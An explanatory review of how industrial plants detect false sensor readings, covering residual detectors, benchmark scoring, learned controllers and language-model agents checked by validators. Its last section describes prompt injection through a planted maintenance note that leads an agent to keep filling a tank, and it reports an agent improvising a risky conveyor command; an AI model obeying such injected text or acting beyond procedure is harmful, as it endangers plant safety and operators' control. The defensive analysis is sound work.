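On the fuel tank, a single-sample threshold of 5 centimetres a minute would let errors add up to 3 metres in an hour. The cumulative-sum test would limit them to 70 centimetres, which is the allowance of 1 centimetre for each of 60 minutes plus the threshold of 10 centimetres.

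Urbina and colleagues found that the cumulative-sum test had a similar advantage over the single-sample test on a SWaT water tank. The tank's inlet valve closes at a reading of 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an undetected error of 0.3 metres is enough to cause a spill. The single-sample test could prevent a spill only with very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. The cumulative-sum test prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

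That average is rough, because it comes from eight hours of normal operation and therefore about three false alarms. It is also a high rate for one tank. Seventeen such detectors would together produce a false alarm every 10 minutes, which is the highest rate for all alarms combined that the EEMUA 191 guide considers very likely acceptable for one operator.

A more accurate model also slows an attacker who is trying to avoid detection. Water with a pH below 5 damages SWaT's filters and pipes. With the most detailed model, an undetected attacker would have needed more than five minutes to lower the pH that far, compared with less than three for a simpler linear model. No model prevented this indefinitely, so the detector only gains time for another safeguard to act.

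The researchers also analysed recorded data from a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. When they predicted a signal from a closely related one as well as from its own past, fewer false values could go undetected, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two signals. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residual at zero while the plant becomes unsafe.

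### Machine-learned detectors on SWaT

Writing a model by hand is slow. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues report in *GeCos Replacing Experts* (2025) that experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board spent months trying to derive a model of SWaT and failed. Many researchers instead train detectors on recordings of normal operation and test them on recordings that include attacks.

SWaT is the most widely used source of such data. According to *SRLR* (2025), the recordings cover 51 sensors and actuators, and the test set has about 450,000 samples, 12% of them recorded during attacks. There are 36 attacks.

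GeCo, the detector that Wolsing and colleagues built, tries many simple equations and keeps the one that best predicts each measurement. For the first SWaT tank it found:

next level = level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

This is almost the same as the tank formula above, so an engineer can check it. GeCo then applies a cumulative-sum test to each measurement separately, which also tells the operator which one looks wrong. The researchers compared it with five earlier detectors. In the table, precision is the share of flagged samples that belong to an attack, and recall is the share of attack samples that the detector flagged. The F1 score combines them:

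F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks detected (of 36) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 95% | 79% | 0.86 | 31 | 4 |
| Invariant | 97% | 69% | 0.81 | 31 | 182 |
| SIMPLE | 71% | 87% | 0.78 | 27 | 18 |
| TABOR | 82% | 75% | 0.78 | 20 | 27 |
| PASAD | 32% | 72% | 0.45 | 16 | 14 |
| Seq2SeqNN | 44% | 11% | 0.18 | 27 | 36 |

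The ranking of detectors depends on the score used. Seq2SeqNN, a neural network, has the worst F1 score but detected as many attacks as SIMPLE, which combines four simple rules. Invariant has by far the most false alarms but also the highest precision, because precision is calculated per sample and most of its false alarms were short.

GeCo's four false alarms amount to about one per day of normal operation. This rate is probably somewhat optimistic, because its developers adjusted some settings for each dataset and did not count false alarms within a minute of an attack. Still, the comparison is broader than usual. Wolsing and colleagues cite a finding that, on average, studies in this field use 1.3 datasets and compare their method with 0.5 others.

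### Scores that flatter a detector

For years, many studies used a more generous scoring method called point adjustment. If a detector flags any sample during an attack, the scorer counts every sample of that attack as detected. The reasoning is that one timely alarm may be enough for operators to respond. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises an F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to the detector.

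The effect is especially large on SWaT, because one attack lasts ten hours and contains about two thirds of all the attack samples. A program that flags one second in a thousand at random will almost certainly flag at least one second of this attack, and point adjustment then credits it with detecting all 36,000. Detecting that attack alone gives the program an F1 score of about 0.79, compared with 0.002 without the adjustment. Point adjustment would give the same credit for an alarm in the ninth hour as for one in the first minute.

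The long attack distorts unadjusted scores too. PASAD flagged 72% of the attack samples but detected fewer than half of the attacks.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random guesses can still do well on the newer scores meant to replace point adjustment. With point adjustment, random guesses reached an F1 of 0.89 on synthetic data. The newer scores worked much better on the main set of 250 real recordings, which did not include SWaT, if a researcher reported a single run. A random detector then came close to the best real detector on at most 11% of recordings. When Lyu instead picked the best of 41 random attempts, that share rose to 98% for affiliation F1, a popular newer score, but stayed at 8% for scores based on the full trade-off between precision and recall.

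Test results also depend on how researchers split the data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors and, for most of them, pools the normal and attack recordings before splitting them into training and test samples. A detector can then learn normal behaviour from the same period it is tested on, which can hide problems that appear when a plant's normal behaviour changes. The paper also uses known attacks to choose the alarm threshold, which few real plants could do.

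### When normal operation changes

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious those problems can be. The researchers took the residuals of five detectors on SWaT and set each threshold so that 1% of the normal training samples exceeded it. In the later test recording, four of the detectors exceeded their thresholds during 78% to 80% of normal operation. The fifth, GeCo, did so during only 1.3%, which is useful support for GeCo because these researchers did not build it.

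The plant's readings had shifted between the recordings, for reasons the study does not identify. Three of the four detectors could still partly distinguish attacks from normal operation, but the fourth, TranAD, did no better than guessing. For NSIBF, one of the three, a threshold based on recent data caught 71% of attack samples and cut false positives to 3.3% of normal time, which is still about 48 minutes a day.

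Updating a detector's baseline for normal readings is also risky, because the new baseline may include data from an attack in progress. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of updating with AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack sample higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a neural network called GDN, updating raised the AUC from 0.45 to 0.79 on WADI, a water distribution testbed. On SWaT, hourly updates lowered it from 0.81 to 0.77 because GDN's reference data absorbed part of the ten-hour attack. Pausing updates while alarms were frequent recovered most of the loss.

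Researchers at RWTH Aachen University also tested a large language model as a detector in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026). Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that monitoring all of SWaT took more memory than a 96-gigabyte computer had. When the researchers gave the model one part of the plant at a time, it raised almost constant alarms, with a partial exception in a section where readings were unusually steady. This is weak evidence about larger models, but it shows that using a language model does not automatically solve the problem of normal variation.

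### Active checks

The methods described so far only observe the plant. An active check makes a small change and tests for the expected response. For example, a radar gauge can stop transmitting at random moments to expose false echoes. Physical watermarking adds a small random signal to the controller's commands. Traces of this signal will appear in true readings but not in a recording from an earlier day, so the method is well suited to detecting replayed values like those in Stuxnet. It can also reveal a stuck sensor.

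The fuel tank's controller could raise or lower the inflow by 10% at random each minute, so the level would rise by 2.2 or 1.8 centimetres instead of 2. The software would subtract 2 from each measured rise, multiply the result by +1 in minutes with extra flow and by −1 in minutes with reduced flow, and then take the average. The average tends towards 0.2 centimetres if the readings are true and towards zero if they are replayed.

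Noise makes this slow. If it scatters each minute's change by 1 centimetre (one standard deviation) and is independent from minute to minute, separating the two averages by three standard deviations takes:

(3 × 1 ÷ 0.2)² = 225 minutes

Changing the flow by 50% would shorten the check to nine minutes, but it would disturb the process and wear out the valve.

The added signal also has to stay secret, because someone who knows it and has a good model of the plant could include the expected response in the false readings. The check needs to run on separate equipment that receives the measurement by another route, because it offers no protection if it runs inside a controller that the attacker has taken over, as happened with Stuxnet.

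A related idea for power grids is to slightly change the electrical properties of selected lines. This changes H, so false data calculated from the old H would generally leave a residual.

### What a false alarm sets off

A detector's false alarms matter more when they trigger an automatic action. Urbina and colleagues call the response to alarms one of the biggest challenges for future work. The simplest response is to tell an operator, who then has to judge another alarm that may be false.

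If the detector trips the plant instead, every false alarm shuts it down needlessly. At GeCo's false-alarm rate on SWaT, this would happen about once a day. An attacker could also stop production easily, by sending an obviously false reading.

Discarding the suspect reading is less drastic, but a false alarm removes a correct measurement. In state estimation, engineers set the threshold to give a chosen probability of a false alarm at each check. With a probability of 1% and an estimate every five minutes, there would be about three false alarms a day, and each could leave the grid without one of its meters until someone restored it.

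A fourth option is to ignore the sensors and control the plant from the model's predictions. Some of the same researchers studied this response in earlier work, focusing on making sure that switching to predictions after a false alarm could never make the plant unsafe. How long a plant can run this way depends on how quickly errors build up. On the fuel tank, a flow meter that reads 1 cubic metre an hour too low would make the predicted level almost 1.7 metres too low after a week.

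## Machine-learned controllers and faulty inputs

Unlike the detectors trained on SWaT, which only raise alarms, a learned controller directly sets the valve or generator, using a rule learned from data or simulations. Most of the controllers described here were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions, usually in a simulated plant, and receives a score after each one. For a building, the score might fall with every unit of energy used and every minute that a room is too warm. The training software then adjusts the controller to make high-scoring actions more likely.

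### A rule with no visible threshold

The ordinary controller on the fuel tank opens the inlet valve by 5 percentage points for every half metre that the measured level is below the setpoint. Anyone who knows this rule can work out how the valve will respond to a false reading.

A learned controller is typically a neural network, which multiplies the readings by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and repeats this in several layers. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained one for a pair of wind turbines. Its input is 88 numbers (four measurements per turbine, each with its ten previous values), and a network of that size has about 28,000 weights. None of these weights is a threshold or a setpoint, so an engineer can't look up the reading at which the controller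 changes its action.

The effect of an error then depends on where the plant happens to be. A network with a single unit is enough to show this. Suppose that training produced the following rule for the fuel tank:

valve opening (%) = 50 + 40 × tanh(5 × (6 − reading in metres))

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If the true level is 6.0 metres and the sensor reads 5.9, the valve opens from 50% to 68%. If the true level is 7.0 metres and the sensor reads 6.9, the same 10-centimetre error moves the valve by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The steep part is easy to find in this formula, but in a network with 88 inputs it lies at combinations of readings that nobody has listed.

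Engineers can still put a limit on the worst case:

change in action ≤ L × change in reading

L, the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest slope of the curve. For the tank it is 40 × 5 = 200 percentage points per metre, so a 10-centimetre error moves the valve by at most 20 percentage points. This bound is close to the actual movement near 6 metres but far above it at 7 metres.

With several readings, the size of the change is usually the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If one of 88 readings is wrong by 0.1, the size is 0.1, but if all 88 are, it is 0.94, so many small errors can have the same effect as one large one. L is also hard to calculate exactly for a big network. Multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives a safe value, but it can be much higher than necessary. Three layers that each amplify by at most 5 give an L of 125, even if no real input gets the full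 amplification in all three, so the resulting bound can be too loose to be useful.

Designers can keep L small during training, but this limits the controller's response to real changes as well as false ones. If L were 20 for the tank, a 10-centimetre change in the reading, real or false, would move the valve by 2 points at most. A trip has no finite L, because the smallest change at the threshold switches it from no action to full action. A learned controller with a small, known L can therefore be less sensitive to a slight error than an ordinary trip.

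The bound covers only one action. That action changes the plant, and the next reading may be false too. In reinforcement learning, such disturbances compound over successive steps, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

### Readings unlike the training data

A small L does not guarantee a sensible action. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a trial in a real building, where the learned controller cut the average daily temperature violation from 1.04 to 0.07 degree-hours. But its training data covered only about a month of winter. On 11 March, a much warmer day, the room temperature rose above the setpoint and the controller did not cool as expected.

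Even when the weather hasn't changed, a faulty sensor can give a neural network inputs unlike those in its training data. For example, the training data may not include a level reading that stays constant while the pump is running. The network will still output a valve position, with no indication that it may be unreliable.

Machine-learned controllers do not always fail in unfamiliar conditions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a controller coped with simulated buildings that were worse insulated than the one it had trained on, although it used more energy in all of them. The experiment did not alter the sensors, so it is only indirect evidence about false readings.

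### Retraining on a drifting sensor

Retraining the model is a common remedy when a plant no longer matches it. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a live simulation of Purdue University's research reactor. The design includes retraining because a model can get worse as operating conditions or the available data change.

The data can change because the plant has changed or because a sensor has drifted. Suppose a cooling controller holds a room at a reading of 24.0°C while the temperature sensor drifts downward by 0.1°C a month. After two years the room is at 26.4°C. The controller's original model, trained when the sensor was accurate, would predict 26.4°C from the heat load and the valve position, and the 2.4°C gap between the prediction and the reading would be easy to notice.

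If the software retrains the model every month on the latest readings, each new version learns that this heat load and valve position produce 24.0°C. The gap between prediction and reading then stays at about 0.1°C, well within the noise, while the room's actual temperature error keeps growing. If the training score uses the same sensor, it is also wrong, and the controller gets the highest score for keeping the room too warm.

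Keeping a copy of the original model for comparison would help, but its predictions also go wrong when a filter clogs or someone adds equipment to the room. A growing gap between its predictions and the sensor's readings is a reason to check the sensor against a calibrated one before retraining, though it doesn't prove drift. The closest measured example is the GDN detector on SWaT, which became worse at finding attacks when its hourly updates included data from part of a ten-hour attack.

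### Running closer to the limit

Optimisation can also remove the margin that used to make a sensor error harmless. Suppose that a chemical reactor has to stay below 100°C and that running it hotter saves money. Operators have always kept the reading at 97°C, and the records show no violations. A controller trained to minimise cost while avoiding recorded violations has every reason to move to 99°C. The sensor, however, reads 2 degrees low:

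| Margin | Reading | True temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 97°C | 99°C | 1 degree below the limit |
| 1 degree | 99°C | 101°C | 1 degree above the limit |

The bias may have existed for years without showing up in the records, because the old margin absorbed it. As a result, the margin looks like pure waste in those records.

Noise also causes more spurious trips when the margin shrinks. With a trip threshold of 100°C and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, raising the operating temperature from 97°C to 99°C cuts the margin from six standard deviations to two. At one sample a second, false crossings rise from one every 32 years to almost 2,000 a day.

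People and conventional optimisation software also give up margins, as the tank's operators did when they raised the setpoint to 8.4 metres. But an operator who raises a setpoint makes a decision that others can question, whereas a learned controller's margin can shrink during training without anyone choosing to reduce it. In the building trial, an updated version of the controller saved energy by keeping the room temperature close to the top of the permitted range. If the sensor had read one degree low, the room would have been about a degree too warm. That matters little in an office, but the same behaviour could be dangerous in a reactor. Designers can prevent it by making the margin a fixed constraint, calculated from the sensor's possible error, that the controller cannot reduce to cut costs.

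### Experiments with false readings

Simulations can show roughly how much damage false readings can do. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a controller for a local grid with 123 connection points and 20 solar installations. The controller set inverters, batteries, capacitors and voltage regulators once an hour to keep every voltage within 5% of normal.

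Chung and Zhang then falsified the voltage readings by up to 10% of the normal value. The simulated attacker knew all the network's weights and used them to calculate which changes would lead to the worst actions. One attack made this calculation in a single step, and the other refined it in 20 small steps. They also trained two further controllers on falsified readings, a method called adversarial training. The table gives the number of voltage violations in 1,200 simulated hours.

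| Training | No attack | Single-step attack | Refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With single-step attacks | Not reported | 0 | 257 |
| With refined attacks | Not reported | 0 | 0 |

The refined attack caused more violations than the single-step attack while changing the readings less. It pushed 44% of the readings to the maximum error, compared with 92% for the single-step attack. The effect of false readings can depend more on which ones are wrong, and in which direction, than on the total size of the error.

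The zeros are impressive, but the tests used the same kinds of attack and the same maximum error as the training. An attacker with full knowledge of the network is also a much harder test than a drifting sensor. Chung and Zhang did not test a conventional controller against the same attacks, so the results do not show that learned control is more fragile. Almost any controller that has to hold the voltage within 5% would act wrongly on voltage readings that are off by 10%.

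In their wind turbine experiment, Quick and colleagues compared training a controller on random errors with training it against an adversary. A turbine slows the air that reaches another turbine downwind. Turning the upwind turbine slightly away from the wind steers this slow air aside and can raise the total output. The learned controller adjusted the turbines' angles every ten seconds in a simulation with winds of 6 to 7 metres a second. The adversary, a second learned program, falsified the readings to reduce the output. Its errors could reach 4 metres a second in wind speed, 10 degrees in wind direction, 20 degrees in turbine angle and 0.5 megawatts in power.

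In the worst case, the controller trained on random errors produced 39% less power than two turbines that simply faced the wind. It also called for angles so extreme that they would probably have broken real turbines. The adversary's errors were no larger than the largest constant errors in the controller's training, but they did more harm because the adversary coordinated several readings and changed them over time. Even in its worst case, a controller trained against a series of adversaries produced 7.9% more power than the turbines that simply faced the wind.

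That last figure is probably too favourable. Quick and colleagues picked the best of many controllers using the same five wind conditions in which they then compared it with the others, and they warn that repeating the training would almost certainly give different results. The simulation had only two turbines and no turbulence. Some of the controllers trained against adversaries also performed worse with correct readings than before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Chung and Zhang did not see this decline. Their adversarially trained controllers scored slightly better than the ordinary one even without an attack. The strength of the false readings used in training may matter here. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* says that the task becomes impossible to learn if they are too strong, while the controller stays fragile if they are too weak.

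The wind study also included a conventional controller that calculated the best angles from a model of the airflow. False readings could erase its gains but could not reduce output below that of the simple arrangement, because of the limits the researchers had placed on its actions. This kind of protection does not require predicting the attack.

Random errors seem to do less harm. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested an AI agent that manages overloaded lines on a small simulated grid. With random disturbances set to 20%, the grid ran about 95% as long before failing as it did without them. The power lines and the load at one substation were especially vulnerable.

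A wrong action does not always lead to a bad result. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated a ventilation system that used a simple threshold rule, not a learned controller, to switch to a higher speed when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. When sensor drift was eight times its normal size, the share of decisions that differed from those of a controller with perfect information rose from 2.59% to 7.00%, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. Even a controller with perfect information only reduced the time carbon dioxide spent above the threshold to 41%, from 48% with no control, so sensor errors had little room to make air quality worse.

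### Learned controllers in working plants

Conventional feedback controllers and optimisers that use an explicit model of the plant still dominate in practice, according to *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulation study of a small reactor. The University of Michigan's *reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) says that reinforcement learning needs extensive validation under more realistic conditions before real-world use.

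Some companies already use learned control for less hazardous tasks. In 2018, Google announced that a learned system was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres. The system read thousands of sensors every five minutes, and the local control system checked each instruction against its own safety limits. Google also confined the learned system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller energy savings to keep a safety margin that an unrestricted optimiser would remove.

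The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemicals company JSR reported in 2022 that a machine-learned controller had run part of a distillation process for 35 days. Operators had previously worked the valves by hand. The plant adopted the controller for regular use the following year.

*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a newer system that controls the chilled-water valves in buildings and keeps learning from each building's data. Every five minutes, one learned component forecasts the temperature of each space and another sets the valves. A third estimates what would have happened without the system, as a baseline for measuring whether the system helped. Continuous learning makes the system adaptable, but the system could also gradually come to treat a drifting sensor's readings as normal.

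The evidence for learned control of a nuclear reactor is less clear. In September, Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026) covered a test at Purdue's PUR-1 reactor that the participating laboratory had announced two months earlier. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes two stages. In the first, an ordinary digital control loop adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho by moving an auxiliary control rod in Indiana. In the second, the team made the loop "further autonomous" with a reinforcement-learning model that ran inside simulation software.

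The test therefore involved a learned model, but the announcement does not specify whether that model's output moved the rod directly. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the model as simulating the reactor's physics, which sounds more like a predictor than a controller. Neither account mentions any trial with false readings.

The stakes were also low. The team was smoothing out small fluctuations in a reactor that produces about enough power for ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). The reactor's safety systems could override the remote commands throughout.

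## Language-model agents that act on plant data

Unlike a learned controller, which turns readings into a number such as a valve position, a language-model agent works with text. Its large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads a description of the plant's condition and proposes an action, such as starting a standby pump or reducing the feed. The hope is that it could deal with faults for which nobody has written a rule. Operators now handle these by piecing together alarms, drawings and procedures under time pressure.

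Researchers at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg have developed one design over several papers. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) places the language model above the plant's ordinary controllers, which keep running. The model makes proposals but has no authority to carry them out.

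### From a detected fault to an action

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tried the design on a simulated chemical reactor whose cooling surfaces slowly foul, in a companion study titled *From Detection to Action*. Ordinary software, not the language model, detects the fault. It compares the readings with their normal ranges and finds that the cooling valve is nearly fully open while the temperature keeps rising. The agent then queries a database of how the equipment is connected, which operating states are allowed and what the limits are. The relevant entries go into the prompt, the text the language model receives.

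The model replies with new setpoints for temperature, level and inlet flow. The cooling valve cannot open much further, but a lower inlet flow reduces the heat produced because less material enters to react. A separate program, the validator, checks the proposal before anything changes in the plant. If the validator rejects it, the reason goes into a new prompt and the model tries again, up to a limit of five in this experiment. After that, a fixed fallback prepared by engineers takes over. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design, in which control passes at this point to a cautious fixed policy or a human operator.

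### What the validator checks

The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues writes the check as:

z = V(x, a, K, M)

V is the validator and z is its output, accept or reject. The plant's state is x, which in practice comes from the current readings. The proposed action is a, K is the database of plant knowledge, and M is a model that predicts what the action would do.

The fastest validators only compare a proposed command with the plant's recorded structure. Language models sometimes make up component names, and this check catches a command to open a nonexistent valve because the database has no entry for it. The check takes almost no time, so the model can make many attempts. But a command can name real equipment and still be physically useless, for example if it sets a temperature that cannot be reached even with the cooling valve fully open.

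A simulation of the plant, called a digital twin, can catch that error. The validator copies the plant's state into the twin, applies the action there and calculates what follows. The language models tested so far are a poor substitute for this calculation. In an experiment with two small heaters, Vyas and Mercangöz found that a model's temperature forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. In one example, the forecast left out heat losses.

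### A correct simulation from a false starting point

The validator is a separate program, but it does not have separate information about the plant. The tutorial describes how the agent builds its prompt with a second formula:

prompt = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h)

Here f is the detected fault, R retrieves the relevant plant knowledge, h lists the reasons for earlier rejections, and Φ combines everything into text. The state x appears in both formulas, so if x is wrong, the model bases its proposal on the wrong state and the validator tests the proposal against that same state.

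Suppose that a 100-cubic-metre tank is 95% full, but its level transmitter reads 60%. The tank gains 1 cubic metre a minute, and the agent proposes to keep filling. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, use a validator that simulates the next 30 minutes. With the same time span, the tank's validator would calculate the middle column:

| | Simulation from the reading | Real tank |
|---|---|---|
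| Volume now | 60 m³ | 95 m³ |
| Time to overflow | 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| After 30 minutes | 90 m³ in the tank | Full, with 25 m³ spilled |

The validator would accept the proposal. A more accurate simulation would produce the same result, because the error is in the starting level. A second language model reviewing the proposal would also use 60% as the starting level. Prompting the agent again would not help either, because that happens only after the validator rejects a proposal.

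A mass balance, which compares the level with the measured flows, would soon reveal a frozen reading, as the cumulative-sum test did on the fuel tank. If the transmitter instead has a constant error of 35 percentage points, its reading still rises by the expected 1 point a minute, so the balance must start from a known level. For example, if the flow meters show that 95 cubic metres have entered since the tank was last empty, a reading of 60% cannot be right.

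An independent level switch is simpler. A switch mounted at 90% would have closed the inlet valve five minutes ago, regardless of the transmitter's reading or the agent's output.

The validator could also run its simulation from several possible levels and accept only actions that are safe from all of them. Vyas and colleagues suggest a version of this for noisy sensors and imperfect plant models. But the range of levels has to include the true one. With an allowance of 5 percentage points either side of 60%, the simulation would still predict no overflow within 30 minutes.

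### Experiments with injected faults

Two of the group's studies included faulty sensors, but each removed part of the difficulty.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas and colleagues simulated a unit that fills three tanks and empties them into a fourth. They ran each of five faults ten times with each of two OpenAI models. When a sensor was faulty, the normal pumping route still worked, so the right response was to keep using it. GPT-4.1-mini did so in all ten runs, but GPT-4o-mini did so in only six because it sometimes switched to the bypass route needlessly. Prompting it again corrected only a third of the failed runs. The researchers had told the agent which fault was present, so the test did not measure whether a model would notice a false reading.

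None of the three faults in the reactor experiment involved a sensor. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. GPT-4o-mini did worst when a cooling valve was stuck near its closed position, succeeding in 4 of 10 runs.

*OperAItor*, published in November 2026, is a larger test. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a plant with a reactor and a distillation column, and ran 20 fault scenarios with four language models and five ways of checking the models' proposals. An additional series for one model brought the total to 500 runs. In five scenarios, the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low.

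That error makes the ordinary controller raise the pressure when it is already at its normal 3.0 bar. The sensor reads 1.8 bar, so the controller closes the hydrogen vent. The reading would return to 3.0 only at a true pressure of 4.2 bar, but a protective function cuts the heating and opens the vent at 4.0 bar. With no agent and no other fault, the biased sensor led to a high liquid level in the column's reboiler, which stopped the plant after about three hours.

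Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The next table shows how many did with an agent. The rule checks test whether the agent has the authority to take an action, cites real evidence and follows the plant's procedures.

| Check on each proposal | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
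| Simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rule checks | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rule checks and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The agents clearly helped, but the type of check made little difference for the first three models. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a gap of one or two stops could be due to chance. Llama improved most with the rule checks, perhaps because they required it to fill in a structured record for each action. In four pump failures, it started the standby pump when it had to complete this record and did nothing without a validator.

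Checking mattered more in the additional series, where GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes. The plant stopped nine times without a validator, eleven times when the same model reviewed its own proposals, and five times when a simulation checked them. In one unchecked run, a drum was leaking and the agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped 23 minutes into the run instead of 46.

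These results do not test the shared-state weakness, because the simulation started from an exact copy of the true plant state even when the controller's pressure sensor was wrong, and the protective functions also used true values. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that they did not evaluate errors in the estimated state. They also do not give a separate success rate for false readings. Two of the five scenarios with a biased sensor were among the seven hardest, but each of those two also involved a leaking drum or a loss of cooling.

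The 2025 study used a fan blowing on one of the heaters as its disturbance and did not include false readings. GPT-3.5's average temperature error was about 35% larger than a conventional controller's. *OperAItor* uses newer models, but they are all small and were released between 2023 and 2025, so its failure rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) leaves performance under sensor noise to future hardware tests.

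If the prompt includes the flow totals, a more capable model might notice that they contradict the level reading. But more information does not always lead to a better decision. In a small follow-up to *OperAItor*, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini sometimes proposed increasing the flow out of a drum that was already draining, even though the prompt included the drum's level.

### Situations without a written procedure

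Xia, Jazdi and colleagues tested how models respond to events their instructions don't cover (*Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, 2024). They recorded 100 decisions at a laboratory production line with conveyors and a robot arm. Written procedures covered 68 of them. The other 32 were unexpected events, including missing parts and sensor failures (Xia, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, 2026).

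GPT-4o gave the correct command in every routine case but in only 41% of the unexpected ones. After further training it scored 100% on both, but the researchers had trained it on the same 100 cases they used to test it, so this score does not show that it could handle new events. They do not report results for sensor failures separately.

In one case a conveyor failed to move, and the model should have alerted the supervisor. Instead, it ordered the conveyor to run backwards for two seconds to clear a possible jam. That may be harmless on a laboratory conveyor, but a similar guess could be dangerous in a chemical plant. An agent can avoid this risk by alerting a person or ordering an emergency stop when it has no procedure to follow.

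Escalating can also be the best available decision. In four *OperAItor* scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its limits, and the program they used to pick the best action selected escalation.

Stopping whenever something looks unfamiliar has a cost, however. Suppose that a plant has two harmless but unlisted situations a week and its agent orders an emergency stop in 5% of them:

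2 × 52 × 0.05 ≈ 5 spurious trips a year

A drifting or disconnected sensor could produce many readings that don't match any written procedure. Alerting an operator costs much less per event than an emergency stop, but it adds to the alarm load and may be too slow for a fast-moving fault. An emergency stop makes sense when waiting is dangerous and the plant can reach a safe state quickly. Otherwise, an alert is usually the better default.

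The rule checks in *OperAItor* require evidence for emergency actions, which limits needless ones. In a separate test, a program made 20 deliberately unacceptable proposals, and the checks blocked 12. Six of these were requests for emergency cooling or for releasing gas from the reactor without the required evidence. The checks can also block an emergency action that is needed if the only sensor that could supply the evidence is the faulty one.

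### Late and repeated actions

The plant keeps changing during the time it takes to check a proposal. In the main *OperAItor* series, GPT-5 nano averaged 8 seconds per decision without a validator and 118 seconds with simulation. Qwen3 8B took 336 seconds with simulation. For the tank that would overflow in five minutes, that answer would come 36 seconds after the overflow began.

Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during each decision, so none of their results include the effect of decision delays. The 2025 heater experiment included it because part of the experiment ran on real hardware. Decisions there took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds, while the heaters continued to follow the previous command. Correct readings could mislead the model because they were out of date by the time it revised a rejected proposal. The temperatures no longer matched what it expected,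 which often led to more attempts and even longer delays.

The tutorial describes response times of tens of seconds as acceptable for batch processes and slow supervisory decisions, but rules out language models where the plant needs a response within milliseconds, as in grid protection.

Agents can also repeat an action that has already worked. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave older models, including GPT-4o, tasks with data files. In one task, an agent calculated an average correctly and then repeated the calculation until it reached its turn limit. The repetition did no harm there, but an agent that repeatedly increased a flow could overfill a tank, especially if the level sensor had frozen.

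### Instructions hidden in plant text

A language model receives its instructions and its data together as text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting an instruction in text that the model will read. In a plant, that text could be a maintenance note, an alarm description or a procedure in the knowledge database. For example, an attacker's note might say that a tank's high-level alarm is faulty and that filling should continue when it sounds. If the agent retrieves the note while handling that alarm, it may keep filling the tank, even though the attacker has not falsified any sensor.

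Vyas and colleagues call prompt injection a credible threat once a model reads plant text, but their tutorial does not test it. Plant text could also mislead a model without an attacker. If nobody deletes a note about a faulty alarm after the repair, the model could dismiss a real alarm.

Restricting the agent's commands limits the damage. In *OperAItor*, the agent cannot change trip thresholds or override the protective functions, so a hidden instruction could not make it do either. The agent could still request any permitted change, including lowering the level setpoint of the leaking drum.

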